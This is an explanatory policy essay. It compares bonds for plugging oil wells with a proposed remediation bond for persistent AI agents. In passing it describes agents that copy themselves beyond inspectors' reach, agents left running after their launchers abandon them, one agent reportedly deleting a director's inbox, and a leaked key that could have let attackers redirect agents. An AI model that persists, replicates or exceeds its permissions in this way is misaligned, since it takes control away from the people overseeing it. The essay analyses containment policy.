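Large companies often sell their ageing wells to small ones. In the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Bipartisan bill to cap unplugged Texas oil wells*, Josh Pollard, a small Texas operator, calls companies like his the "buzzards" of the industry because they live on what the big firms leave behind. A small firm with low overheads can produce oil that a large one would leave in the ground, but the sales pass the duty to plug to the firms least able to pay for it. The online appendix to Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) reports that the smallest fifth of Texas producers around 2000 each had revenue of less than about $26,600 a year. Plugging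 one well could cost such a firm most of a year's revenue or more.

An operator can also put off the work by reporting a well as "temporarily" idle with little intention of using it again. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, calls inactive wells the "feedstock" for future orphaned wells, which are unplugged wells with no solvent owner. If the operator goes bankrupt while the well is idle, the state becomes responsible for plugging it. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, puts the state's potential liability at more than $15 billion.

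### Bonds and what plugging costs

A bond is meant to ensure that there is money for cleanup even if the operator is gone. With a cash bond, the operator deposits the money and gets it back after cleaning up. With a surety bond, another company, called the surety, promises to pay up to a fixed amount if the operator fails to do the work. The operator pays the surety a premium and may have to pledge collateral. A surety bond ties up less of the operator's money than a cash bond, and it gives the surety a reason to check whether the operator is careful and solvent. A blanket bond covers many wells, such as all of an operator's wells in one state.

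The federal Bureau of Land Management oversees drilling on public land. In 2018 it held bonds worth an average of $2,122 a well, slightly less than the $2,207 it had held ten years earlier, according to GAO's *Bureau of Land Management Should Address Risks from Insufficient Bonds* (2019). GAO put the cost of plugging a well and restoring the land at $20,000 in cheap cases and $145,000 in expensive ones. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Oil and Gas Bonding Fact Sheet* (2021) adds that 84% of the bonds, covering 99.5% of the wells, were too small to pay even the lower amount. The other bonds were presumably large enough because they covered only one or two wells each.

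GAO also found that BLM had identified 89 new orphaned wells between July 2017 and April 2019. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Federal Royalties on Energy Resources Remain at 1951 Levels* (2019) compares their estimated cleanup cost of $46 million with $188,858 in available bonds. The bond figure is exactly 89 times the average bond, so it probably doesn't record what those operators had posted. The cleanup estimate is more informative. It comes to about $517,000 a well, over three times GAO's figure for an expensive well. A few very costly sites may account for much of the total, but operators also have the most to gain by abandoning the wells that cost the most to plug.

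Raimi and colleagues collected costs for up to 19,500 wells, mostly from contracts that state regulators had signed to plug orphaned ones.

| Cost per well | Plugging only | Plugging and surface restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas, average | $6,568 | No data |
| Texas, average | $25,055 | $75,307 |
| Montana, average | No data | $15,335 |
| Pennsylvania, average | No data | $48,703 |
| New Mexico, average | No data | $171,652 |
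| All wells, average | $20,318 | $75,579 |
| All wells, median | $14,451 | $52,629 |

The paper's abstract gives $20,000 and $76,000 as medians, but its tables show that they are averages, which a few very expensive wells raise. The two columns cover different wells, so the difference between them is not the cost of restoring the surface.

Each additional 1,000 feet of depth raises the cost by 20%, so a well that is 5,000 feet deeper costs about two and a half times as much. Gas wells cost 9% more than oil wells, older wells cost more than newer ones, and hilly ground raises the cost further. Each well added to a contract cuts the cost per well by 3%. A regulator knows most of these facts before anyone drills and could set each bond accordingly. But bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphaned well in 11 of the 13 states examined in *Managing Environmental Liability*.

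### Paying for the wells already orphaned

States had documented 117,672 orphaned wells in 2023, according to *Drone-Based Statistical Detection of Methane Anomalies*. Meehan, a petroleum engineer at Texas A&M University, put the number at more than 117,000 in December 2025 and expected it to grow as agencies went through old records. A count from April 2022 was higher, at 123,318. States disagree about what to count, so the drop doesn't show that the problem is shrinking. There may be another 310,000 to 800,000 orphaned wells that no agency has properly recorded, many of them older than the agencies.

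In 2021 Congress voted $4.7 billion to plug orphaned wells. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (Raimi and Cilento, 2026) examines work that some of that money paid for in Michigan, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Texas and West Virginia. The work cost about $145 million, at an average of $67,000 a site, which implies roughly 2,200 sites. At that average, the full $4.7 billion would cover about 70,000 wells, or 60% of the documented orphaned wells.

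Raimi and Cilento estimate the benefits of this work at only $30 million to $40 million, mostly from higher property values. Where states had measured methane, plugging cost more than the climate damage it avoided in 75% to 80% of cases. Raimi and Cilento warn that their data are limited, but they expect that plugging the worst wells first would easily pass a cost-benefit test in most cases.

Their result implies a benefit of about $14,000 to $18,000 a site. Boomhower estimates in an appendix that an orphaned well in Texas causes $119,900 of damage, of which $109,000 is the risk to groundwater. The groundwater figure depends on a survey that asked Texans how much they would pay to prevent contamination, and Boomhower recommends treating it cautiously. Whether an average orphaned well is worth plugging therefore depends heavily on how one values a small chance of contaminating somebody's water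 supply.

There is a case for charging the operator in advance even if plugging isn't always worthwhile. A company that has to set aside $67,000 is less likely to drill a well that would earn less than that after its other costs, and public money spent decades later can't have that effect.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence that bonds change behaviour comes from Boomhower's study of a Texas law passed in June 2001. From March 2002, every operator had to post a bond or other financial security when it renewed its annual licence. The Railroad Commission assigns the renewal months, so firms could not choose when the rule first applied to them, and firms with different renewal months had similar output and numbers of leases. For a year, Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had to post a bond with similar firms that did not, in the same month and at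 the same oil price.

This comparison works for output, but Boomhower studied firms leaving the industry by looking for a jump in exits when the rule took effect. The table shows the share of operators that left in each March-to-February year.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
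| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

The rule drove out small firms and had almost no effect on the largest. Boomhower compared Texas producers with those in Louisiana, which had not changed its rules, to check whether a national slump had caused the exits. Relative to Louisiana, the exit rate in Texas rose by 7.5 percentage points in 2002, close to the 6.6-point rise in the Texas data alone.

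Output among the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% when they had to post a bond. Licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect on output. Much of the oil was still produced, because other companies took over the leases. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed operator in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9% in the surrounding years. Boomhower found that most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and that production may have been doing more harm than good.

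Firms leaving the industry left behind about 16 orphaned wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Allowing for the number of leases each firm had, orphaned wells fell by 65%. Violations of rules on water protection and inactive wells fell by about a quarter overall and by a third among the smallest 80% of firms. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% in the comparison with Louisiana.

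These results are consistent with the judgment-proof problem, in which small firms take risks they cannot pay for. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. A careless firm with little money would therefore have had to pay more, improve or leave.

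The evidence on orphaned wells, violations and blowouts is weaker than the evidence on output because it comes from comparing earlier years with later ones, and something else might have changed in between. Boomhower checked every other rule that the commission introduced or amended in 2001 and 2002 and found that they were mostly procedural. The comparison with Louisiana also helps, but that state has far fewer operators, so the estimates are less precise. Half of the blowout records lacked the permit number needed to identify the driller, so Boomhower had to use statewide totals.

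The count of orphaned wells comes from a 2014 list that omits some wells the state had already plugged. The state had more time to plug older wells, so the omission probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was.

The study also doesn't show that the bonds were large enough to pay for plugging when a firm failed. An operator may behave better because a surety is watching, even if the bond would cover only part of the bill. In Texas, the state's claim for environmental costs is paid before an insolvent producer's lenders. Where lenders come first, a firm can borrow against everything it owns and leave little for cleanup, so the same bond might work differently there.

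### The 2024 federal rule

In April 2024, the Bureau of Land Management raised federal minimum bonds for the first time in more than 60 years, after the Government Accountability Office and the Interior Department's inspector general had repeatedly warned that the amounts were too low. In June 2026, the bureau proposed reversing the increase (*Oil and Gas Leasing*, 2026).

| Type of bond | Old minimum | Year set | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
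|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | 1960 | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| All leases in one state | $25,000 | 1951 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| All leases nationwide | $150,000 | 1951 | Abolished | Undecided; $150,000 if restored |

American consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since 1960, so $10,000 then would be about $110,000 now. Most of the increase for a single lease therefore only made up for inflation.

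Comments on the proposal closed on 24 August 2026, and there were no reports of a final decision by early December. The 2024 minimums are still the law, but many operators do not have to meet them yet. BLM's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* moved the deadline for increasing existing statewide bonds from 22 June 2026 to 22 June 2027, which is also the deadline for bonds on single leases. If BLM completes the reversal before then, the higher amounts will never have applied to many of the wells they were meant for.

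The House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2026) oppose the proposal because they say it fails to protect taxpayers and private landowners. BLM itself accepts that lower minimums could give operators less reason to restore their sites. It expects to manage that risk by reviewing every bond at least once every five years and raising the inadequate ones.

Such reviews have a poor record. According to WORC, a network of community groups in the rural West, 82% of BLM's bonds were still at the minimum when GAO examined them in 2019, even though BLM already had a process for increasing them. BLM has since introduced standard risk scores and strict deadlines for its reviews, so they may work better now. But a minimum protects the public even when nobody does a review.

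### The objections of small producers

The industry's main objection is that small operators can't get large bonds. During the 2024 rulemaking, many told BLM that sureties demand high premiums and a lot of collateral, and that they might not be able to afford the new amounts. *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick* (2025) makes a similar argument against higher requirements in New Mexico, calling the case for them a "theoretical model" and questioning whether surety and insurance markets could supply the bonds. BLM adds that money tied up in bonds is not available for drilling.

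The Texas evidence supports part of this objection. Small firms left in large numbers, and those that stayed produced less. But most of their production went to other companies, so a rule can hurt small producers without greatly reducing the country's oil output.

The total cost also seems modest. BLM's economic analysis, quoted in WORC's *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision*, estimates that the lower minimums would save operators $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year, or about $80 to $170 for each of the 91,006 federal wells that can produce. The same analysis estimates a smaller cost to BLM and the public of $1.3 million to $3 million a year, plus the environmental effects of leaving wells unplugged for longer, which it does not price. That estimate looks low compared with the $46 million cleanup cost of the wells that BLM found in less than two years, even if higher bonds would have covered only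 part of it.

Although the average is $170 a well, a firm with one well and poor credit has to find $150,000 before it can drill if the surety wants full collateral. In Texas around 2000, two fifths of producers had annual revenue of less than about $86,000. Some may have been careful operators whom sureties did not want as customers because their business was too small.

Lowering the bond for everyone is a poor solution because it also helps the firms that sureties have good reason to avoid. Regulators could instead let a new operator build up its bond early, while the well still earns income. If a firm can't set aside the cost of plugging even then, the public will probably have to pay it.

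### Bad terms and the limits of bonds

Most of the failures come from the terms of the bonds. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) cites a BLM estimate that cleaning up a well costs $71,000 on average. Based on that average, the table shows how much of the cleanup bill would be left if an operator posted the minimum bond and then disappeared.

| Minimum bond | Wells covered | Cleanup cost | Left for the public |
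|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000, one lease | 1 | $71,000 | $61,000 |
| $150,000, one lease | 1 | $71,000 | $0 |
| $150,000, one lease | 10 | $710,000 | $560,000 |
| $25,000, statewide | 100 | $7.1 million | $7,075,000 |
| $500,000, statewide | 100 | $7.1 million | $6.6 million |

The last column also shows roughly how much an operator with no other assets saves by abandoning its wells. The 2024 rule removes that incentive for a lease with one or two wells, but hardly reduces it for a firm with a hundred.

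Blanket bonds further weaken the incentive to plug wells, because an operator that plugs one well out of a hundred may get nothing back until it has dealt with the other ninety-nine. Before BLM abolished nationwide bonds, the average one covered 295 wells and was worth $671 a well, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Critics were right about those bonds, but a separate bond for each well, set according to its depth and age, would not have the same defect.

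Blanket bonds also make it easy to pass wells to financially weaker firms. A buyer with a statewide bond can add a hundred old wells without raising the minimum bond it must post, even if the seller was rich and the buyer is nearly broke. The obvious time for a regulator to ask for more money is before it approves the sale, while the seller still needs that approval and can be made to contribute.

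Rules on idle wells have a similar gap. If an operator can call a well temporarily idle for decades, the bond never comes due while the firm is still solvent. In May 2025 the Texas Legislature passed a bill requiring operators to plug wells that have been inactive for at least 15 years (Texas Tribune, 2025). That is better than no limit, but many small firms will not last 15 years. BLM's current policy calls for a bond that covers the full liability once more than half of an operator's wells are idle. An operator can avoid this by keeping one poor well running for every idle one.

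Even with better terms, bonds would not cover the full cost of plugging every well. Some wells cost over $1 million to plug, and a regulator who demanded that much for every well would stop a lot of harmless drilling. If bonds are set at the average cost, somebody still has to pay the excess for the most expensive wells.

Oil and gas companies also tend to fail at the same time. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year of the pandemic slump. When prices collapse, many bonds come due at once, and few firms want to buy a struggling competitor's old wells.

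Introducing bonds late is difficult too. The Texas firms that gave up their licences in 2002 did so to avoid posting the new bond, which therefore could not pay for any wells they abandoned. A new bond also cannot pay for the hundreds of thousands of wells whose operators disappeared long ago. Taxpayers or a levy on the companies still in business must pay for those.

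## Designing a remediation bond for AI agents

Most of the trouble with well bonds came from governments setting the amounts too low and adopting rules after thousands of operators had gone. They could still avoid both mistakes with persistent agents, because few ownerless ones exist yet. Under a remediation bond, a launcher would post money or a guarantee before starting an agent and get it back after proving that the agent had shut down for good. Otherwise the bond would pay for the cleanup.

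### The theory of assurance bonds

By the early 1990s, two principles about pollution had wide support but were hard for governments to apply. Under the precautionary principle, governments should act before they have proof of harm, but the principle provides little legal guidance. The polluter-pays principle doesn't specify how much the polluter should pay, or when, if nobody knows how bad the damage will be. Costanza and Cornwell (1992) argue that a refundable deposit can help governments apply both, because it makes polluters pay for uncertainty as well as damage.

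Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, had already described such a scheme. A firm would pay directly for any damage it was already causing and post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause in future. A neutral party would hold the money in escrow. The firm would get the bond back, with part of the interest, only if it could prove that the feared damage had not occurred or would not occur. If there was damage, the bond would pay for repairs and compensate the victims.

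A bond shifts the burden of proof to the launcher, who has to show that the agent is gone, whereas in a lawsuit a hospital has to show who left the agent on its server. The bond also gives the launcher a reason to find out how much harm the agent could do, since a lower estimate means a smaller bond.

Taken literally, the scheme would set each bond at the worst damage an agent could cause, which would stop almost every launch. An agent with even a tiny chance of causing a $10 billion disaster would need a $10 billion bond, which would cost $300 million a year if the surety charged 3%. A workable bond would have to cover only the cleanup and leave other damage to liability law and insurance.

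American law already requires operators of landfills, oil tankers, mines and nuclear power stations to provide financial assurance. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, defends these rules as a complement to liability, which is worth little against a firm that has dissolved or gone bankrupt. Boyd cites a government study in which 37 of 40 medium-sized waste disposal firms had estimated obligations larger than their net worth.

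### How well agents suit a bond

Economists have studied a similar bond, which workers would post and lose if they shirked. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) uses that research to identify three limits: moral hazard (one side can cheat without the other noticing), liquidity constraints (many people can't raise the money) and legal restrictions.

Those limits and the experience with wells suggest five conditions for a successful bond. Regulators should know roughly what cleanup costs, only a few parties should have to post bonds, and outsiders should be able to observe what those parties do. The obligation should end on a fixed date, and whoever holds the money should be trustworthy. Agents don't fully meet any of these conditions, though good rules would help with most of them.

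The cost of cleaning up after an ownerless agent is uncertain because nobody has published a figure. The hypothetical cleanup costs $570,000, but changing one assumption at a time gives totals from $25,500 to $1,070,000. A regulator can estimate the cost of plugging a well from its depth and age. For an agent, the cost depends on how many servers it can reach and how many copies it can start, and a regulator would have to limit both before estimating it.

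There are also too many launchers for officials to check. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that Moltbook, an online forum where only agents can post, opened in late January 2026 and had more than 2.8 million registered agents by early March. Reviewing each agent for ten minutes would take one official about 230 years of full-time work. The task would be more manageable if hosts did the checking and most agents were exempt.

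Outsiders can observe only some of what an agent does. Li, an actuary, points out that agents leave a thin audit trail and may respond differently to the same situation. When an agent running on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, it was hard to reconstruct what it had done and why. A bond that depended on good behaviour would therefore cause many disputes. The bond should instead depend on whether the agent is still running on a known server, which is much easier to check. Even then, a launcher could shut down 39 of 40 copies and quietly leave the last one running elsewhere.

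Persistent agents have no natural end date, but a 90-day permission that a person has to renew would give them one.

Whoever holds the bond may also misuse it. *Optimal environmental policy design for mine rehabilitation and pollution* (White, Doole and colleagues, 2012) repeats a warning from Shogren and colleagues that regulators may claim the bonds of firms that have kept their promises, simply to raise revenue. A host that held its customers' bonds would have the same incentive, and might go bankrupt while holding the money.

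### Preventing abandonment and paying for cleanup

White and colleagues studied mining in Australia and New Zealand, where regulators want a bond to provide money to restore the land if the firm fails and to give the firm a reason to restore it promptly. The economist Jan Tinbergen argued that a government needs at least as many policies as it has aims, so a bond alone is unlikely to be the best choice. In their case study of a mineral sands firm, a yearly tax on damaged land was usually more efficient than a bond, but combining the two could serve both aims.

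The $10,000 expiry safeguard cuts the chance of abandonment from 10% to 1%, so it is worth buying only if the launcher stands to lose about $111,000 when an agent is abandoned. A bond that pays for the whole cleanup must be much larger, at $570,000. The table uses an assumed surety fee of 3% of the bond each year. White and colleagues used 2.5% for mines, but nobody knows what sureties would charge for agents.

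| Purpose of the bond | Amount | Yearly charge | Multiple of the $200 launch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the safeguard worth buying | $111,000 | $3,330 | 17 |
| Pay for the whole cleanup | $570,000 | $17,100 | 86 |

Suppose the agent runs for a year and earns $20,000, as in the earlier example. After buying the safeguard, the launcher has $10,000 left. The smaller bond would cost a third of that. The larger bond, like any bond above about $333,000, would cost more than the full $10,000 and stop a launch that would otherwise benefit society.

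A smaller bond combined with a common fund would serve both aims more cheaply. A launcher who stands to lose exactly $111,000 gains nothing by buying the safeguard, so the regulator would ask for a little more, say $120,000. If the launcher abandons the agent, the bond leaves $450,000 of the cleanup uncovered. With the safeguard, this happens in one launch out of a hundred, so each launcher would pay $4,500 into the fund. The $3,600 charge for the bond brings the total to $8,100, less than half the cost of a full bond. The launcher keeps $1,900, or $700 after allowing for the 1% chance of losing $120,000.

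The fund is cheaper because a full bond would tie up $570,000 for every agent, even though only one in a hundred would need it. But this depends on launchers using the safeguard. If one in ten abandoned their agents, the fund would need $45,000 from each launcher.

### Who loses money when a guarantor pays

A launcher who posts a cash deposit loses it by abandoning the agent, but with a guarantee, the loss may fall on somebody else. A launcher who pays a surety $3,600 and then disappears has paid no more than one who shuts the agent down properly. The surety loses $120,000, even though the launcher decided not to buy the safeguard.

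| Arrangement for a $120,000 bond | Launcher's gain from the safeguard | Buys it for $10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | $10,800 | Yes |
| Surety that recovers nothing from the launcher | $0 | No |
| Surety that recovers the launcher's only $50,000 | $4,500 | No |
| Surety that holds $120,000 in collateral | $10,800 | Yes |
| Surety that checks for the safeguard and charges $1,200 with it or $12,000 without it | $10,800 | Yes |

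A guarantee therefore makes the launcher careful only if the surety can recover enough of its money, or if it monitors the launcher and charges according to the risk. Sureties have good reason to do both. They treat a bond more like a loan than an insurance policy and expect the customer to repay any claim. A surety that charged every launcher 3% without checking would collect $3,600 from each launcher without the safeguard but pay out an average of $12,000. Boyd says that guarantors bring a "self-interested set of eyes" to a firm's risks, which saves the regulator some work.

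A launcher who has only $50,000 can't pledge $120,000 in collateral, so they would need a surety willing to rely on inspections instead.

### What insurers exclude

Insurers could also act as guarantors, but many want less exposure to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for some of its professional and directors' liability policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Not every insurer uses such clauses, and some sell policies designed for AI, but developers can't buy enough cover for very large losses.

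Even without these exclusions, general liability insurance would rarely pay to remove an idle agent, because it covers injury and damage to other people, and an idle agent may not have caused any. A host's cyber insurance may pay to investigate a break-in, but a forgotten agent may not count as one because it was authorized to run on the server.

The problems Li describes also make it hard to set a premium, since an insurer has to predict everything an agent might do. A surety only has to judge whether the launcher will shut the agent down, which is easier. Cleanup bonds might therefore be available even where insurance against the agent's conduct is not.

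### The terms of the bond

The bond would apply to agents that can pay for their own hosting or start copies with other hosts, which covers Level 2 and above on Qu and colleagues' scale. Agents that expire by default would be exempt. The launcher would post the bond, since the launcher decides which safeguards to use. The host would have to check the bond before starting the agent, and would owe the same amount if it ran the agent without one. This would give the public somebody to charge if the launcher used a false name.

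A bond of this size would hardly affect a developer such as OpenAI, whose review of its own agents in September cost more than $120,000 every six hours. Liability is a better tool against large developers.

An independent escrow company would hold cash bonds in ordinary currency. Bonds can also take the form of insurance policies, letters of credit, bank guarantees or trust funds (Aghakazemjourabbaf and Insley, 2020). According to White and colleagues, most of Australia and New Zealand requires a bank to guarantee mining bonds unconditionally, so that a firm can't avoid paying by declaring bankruptcy. Bonds for agents need the same rule. Any money claimed should go directly to whoever does the cleanup, because a regulator that can't keep the money has less reason to claim it unfairly.

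#### Copies and access

A regulator could estimate the cleanup cost from the number of servers the agent can reach (N) and the number of copies it may start (K):

$$C = 5.50N + 500K$$

The $5.50 per server covers a $5 search and a recheck of one server in ten. The bond would equal the estimated cost, up to $120,000, and the launcher would pay 1% of any estimated cost above that into the fund each year.

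| Agent | Servers | Copies | Cleanup cost | Bond | Launcher's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confined to one company's network | 1,000 | 1 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $180 |
| Confined to part of one cloud | 5,000 | 10 | $32,500 | $32,500 | $975 |
| The original example | 100,000 | 40 | $570,000 | $120,000 | $8,100 |
| Twice the copies | 100,000 | 80 | $590,000 | $120,000 | $8,300 |
| Twice the servers | 200,000 | 40 | $1,120,000 | $120,000 | $13,600 |

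Access affects the cost much more than the number of copies does. In the last row, the launcher would owe more than the $10,000 left after buying the safeguard, so it would not launch the agent. Not launching is the right result, because the expected cleanup cost would be $11,200 even with the safeguard.

The bond also has to exceed the cost of shutting the agents down properly. If removing 40 copies costs $20,000, a launcher who posted a $10,000 bond would save money by abandoning them.

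If an agent can copy itself faster than inspectors can remove it, its cleanup cost has no limit. No bond would be large enough, so hosts should refuse to run it. For other agents, the launcher would increase the bond before giving them wider access. Aghakazemjourabbaf and Insley similarly argue that the value of a surety for industrial waste should ideally change with the expected cleanup cost.

#### Proving shutdown

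To get the bond back, the launcher would list every copy, and each host would confirm that it had stopped the copies on its servers. The hosts would also delete the agent's files and wallet keys, so that a later payment could not restart it. The escrow company would wait 90 days before returning the money. Any copy missing from the list would need a renewal during that time, at least on hosts that follow the rules. The wait would cost the launcher about $890 in surety charges.

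None of this would rule out a copy running on a hijacked computer, so the launcher would have to remain liable for any copy found after the bond was returned.

#### Losing the bond

The regulator could claim the bond if an agent was still running 14 days after its permission had lapsed, if it had more copies or wider access than the launcher had declared, or if the launcher had lied about shutting it down. The regulator would not have to prove that the launcher was careless or that the agent had done harm.

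These triggers would also protect launchers from paying for other people's attacks. Li reports that Moltbook exposed a database key that would have let anyone change the posts that thousands of agents were reading and acting on. If an attacker had used the key to misdirect an agent, the launcher could have kept the bond by shutting the agent down.

The regulator would take only what the cleanup cost, up to the full bond. A launcher should not lose $120,000 over one forgotten copy that a host removed for $500, and American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty out of proportion to the loss. An independent tribunal could hear appeals, but the cleanup would start immediately.

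### Exempting agents that expire

Satellites in low orbits eventually fall and burn up on their own, while those in higher orbits can stay up for centuries. *Bonds Improve Post Mission Disposal Compliance* reports that only 40% of satellites in orbits that don't clear naturally came down successfully between 2010 and 2024, and evaluates an escrow bond as a way to raise that rate.

Agents that expire by default are like the satellites in low orbits and could be exempt from the bond. To qualify, an agent would need an end date that its host enforces and only a person can extend, and it would have to be unable to start copies of itself elsewhere or rent another server. The forgotten inbox assistant and most agents that companies use would qualify. Renewals would cost about $20 a year by the earlier estimate, compared with $8,100 for the bond and the fund.

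Such a large saving would encourage false claims. A launcher might say that a person approves each renewal when a script does, or give a supposedly confined agent the password to another cloud account. The host should therefore have to certify that the agent qualifies, and pay for the cleanup if it doesn't. Hosts would then have a reason to test that the agent stops on its end date and to block its access to other providers. They might charge for this, but checking a standard shut-off on their own machines should be far cheaper than guaranteeing $120,000.

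### Other ways to put money at stake

The Agentic Risk Standard sets rules for handling money when an agent works for a customer. Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies published it in April 2026. As Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, an escrow account holds the agent's fee until somebody has verified the work. The company providing the agent must post collateral before it can use a customer's money, and an underwriter can promise to reimburse the customer in return for a premium.

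The standard would help a customer whose agent gambled away $10,000 instead of converting it into Canadian dollars, but not a hospital that found the agent on its server, because the hospital was never a customer. It could support a remediation bond if it let third parties make claims and kept the collateral in place until the agent shut down.

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) suggests that agents stake cryptocurrency as collateral for the harm they cause, with larger stakes for agents with poor reputations. A program on a blockchain could hold the stake, so nobody would have to trust a regulator with it. But the program couldn't check whether a server was clean. Somebody would have to report that, and Xu considers reliable reporting of real-world events to a blockchain an unsolved problem. Cryptocurrency can also lose value quickly. If a $120,000 stake fell by half, it would be too small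 to make the safeguard worth buying.

Xu would also let agents stake their reputation. That stake might discourage an agent from cheating its regular customers, but it can't fund a search of 100,000 servers. Xu recommends holding the agent's human sponsor liable at first and moving gradually towards insurance and stakes.

An agent with the limited legal status that Qu and colleagues discuss could also post its own bond. A new agent has no earnings, so the launcher would have to provide the money or let the agent run without a bond at first. Once the agent posted its own money, a launcher who had abandoned the agent would lose nothing if the regulator claimed the bond. Qu and colleagues would keep people liable too, especially when an agent lacks required safeguards. A missing bond could count as a missing safeguard.

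Catastrophe bonds are another possible model. Insurers have used them since the 1990s to share the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes with investors. The investors' money usually stays in escrow for three to five years. If a disaster meets the conditions in the contract, the money pays for the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back with interest. An AI developer could sell a similar bond that paid out if, for example, independent inspectors found more than 100 copies of its agent on computers whose owners had not agreed to host them.

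The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, and investors would demand more interest from a developer they considered careless. If investors put the chance of a payout at 1% a year, a $10 million bond would have to pay them at least $100,000 a year more than a safe investment. But the developer would not lose the $10 million if its agents escaped, so it would have less reason to be careful after selling the bond. Investors would need auditors to check the developer's precautions, and the auditors would have to be independent of the developer even if it paid them. The bond and audits are too expensive for a $200 launch, but they might suit a large developer whose agents could cause very expensive cleanups.

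### Objections

#### Hobbyists and open-source projects

A yearly cost of $8,100 for an agent that costs $200 to launch would make many experiments unaffordable. But the exemption for agents that expire would protect most hobbyists. People who publish open-source software would have to post a bond only if they launched an agent themselves.

Experiments with self-funding agents would still need a bond, but it could be small if the agents stayed in one place. Spore.fun's 14 agents ran on a single company's network. If they could have reached 1,000 servers, a hypothetical figure, the bond would have been $12,500 and would have cost $375 a year.

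Launchers who can't find a surety could join a bond pool, in which a group of firms shares the risk, or pay gradually into a trust. The Congressional Budget Office's *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands* (2003) lists both as options for mining. A pool would need to check its members, or careful firms would pay to clean up after careless ones.

Hobbyists could also start with one copy on one host and get permission for more after several clean shutdowns. Shogren and colleagues consider a similar alternative to bonds for workers, pay that rises over time, since people who expect higher pay later have a reason to keep their jobs. Hobbyists would need no savings to earn permission this way, but the arrangement would not deter someone who planned to release only one agent and disappear.

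#### Advantages for large firms

Large companies would find it easier to get bonds. Boyd notes that most American assurance programmes let wealthy firms comply by showing they have enough assets and a good credit rating. If agent rules did the same, a company with 1,000 agents could avoid $3.6 million a year in surety charges, while smaller competitors would still have to pay such charges.

A regulator could sensibly refuse to accept a company's own balance sheet as a guarantee, because a firm that is rich when it launches an agent may be bankrupt by the time the agent needs removing. But sureties would still charge well-known companies less, sometimes for good reasons, and bonds would probably shift some business to larger firms, as they did in the Texas oil industry.

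#### Launches from abroad

A launcher could move to a country that doesn't require bonds. Qu and colleagues argue that regulation may reduce lawful launches without stopping anonymous ones, and a bond would make unlawful launches relatively cheaper. Requiring local hosts and payment companies to refuse agents without bonds would help, but those agents could still run on hijacked computers or with foreign hosts willing to accept them.

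Lawful launchers could not afford to pay for cleaning up agents launched without a bond. If there were one abandoned agent without a bond for every 100 agents with one, cleaning it up would raise each lawful launcher's yearly payment by $5,700, from $8,100 to $13,800. That is more than the launcher in the example has left after buying the safeguard. The money would have to come from a wider group, for example through a levy on computing.

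#### Guesswork in pricing

Every amount here depends on an invented example. If inspecting a server cost 5 cents instead of $5, the cleanup would cost $25,500, and a $120,000 bond would be almost five times the amount needed. According to Lichtenberg, the Agentic Risk Standard team also expects pricing agents' risks to be the main bottleneck. Regulators could correct early mistakes by publishing every claim and adjusting the amounts each year, but launchers would pay for the mistakes until then.

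If officials already know that a $10,000 safeguard works, they could require it and save the launcher the $3,600 surety charge. A bond is more useful when launchers might find a better safeguard. Under a bond, a launcher who discovered an equally effective $1,000 safeguard could switch to it at once, whereas a rule might still require the old one. Costanza and Perrings wanted bonds to encourage this kind of innovation in pollution control.

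A simple expiry rule is probably enough for agents that can't leave their host. The case for a bond is stronger for agents that can pay their own running costs or copy themselves, because nobody yet knows which safeguards work best for them. If a mandatory safeguard fails, the mandate provides no money for the cleanup.
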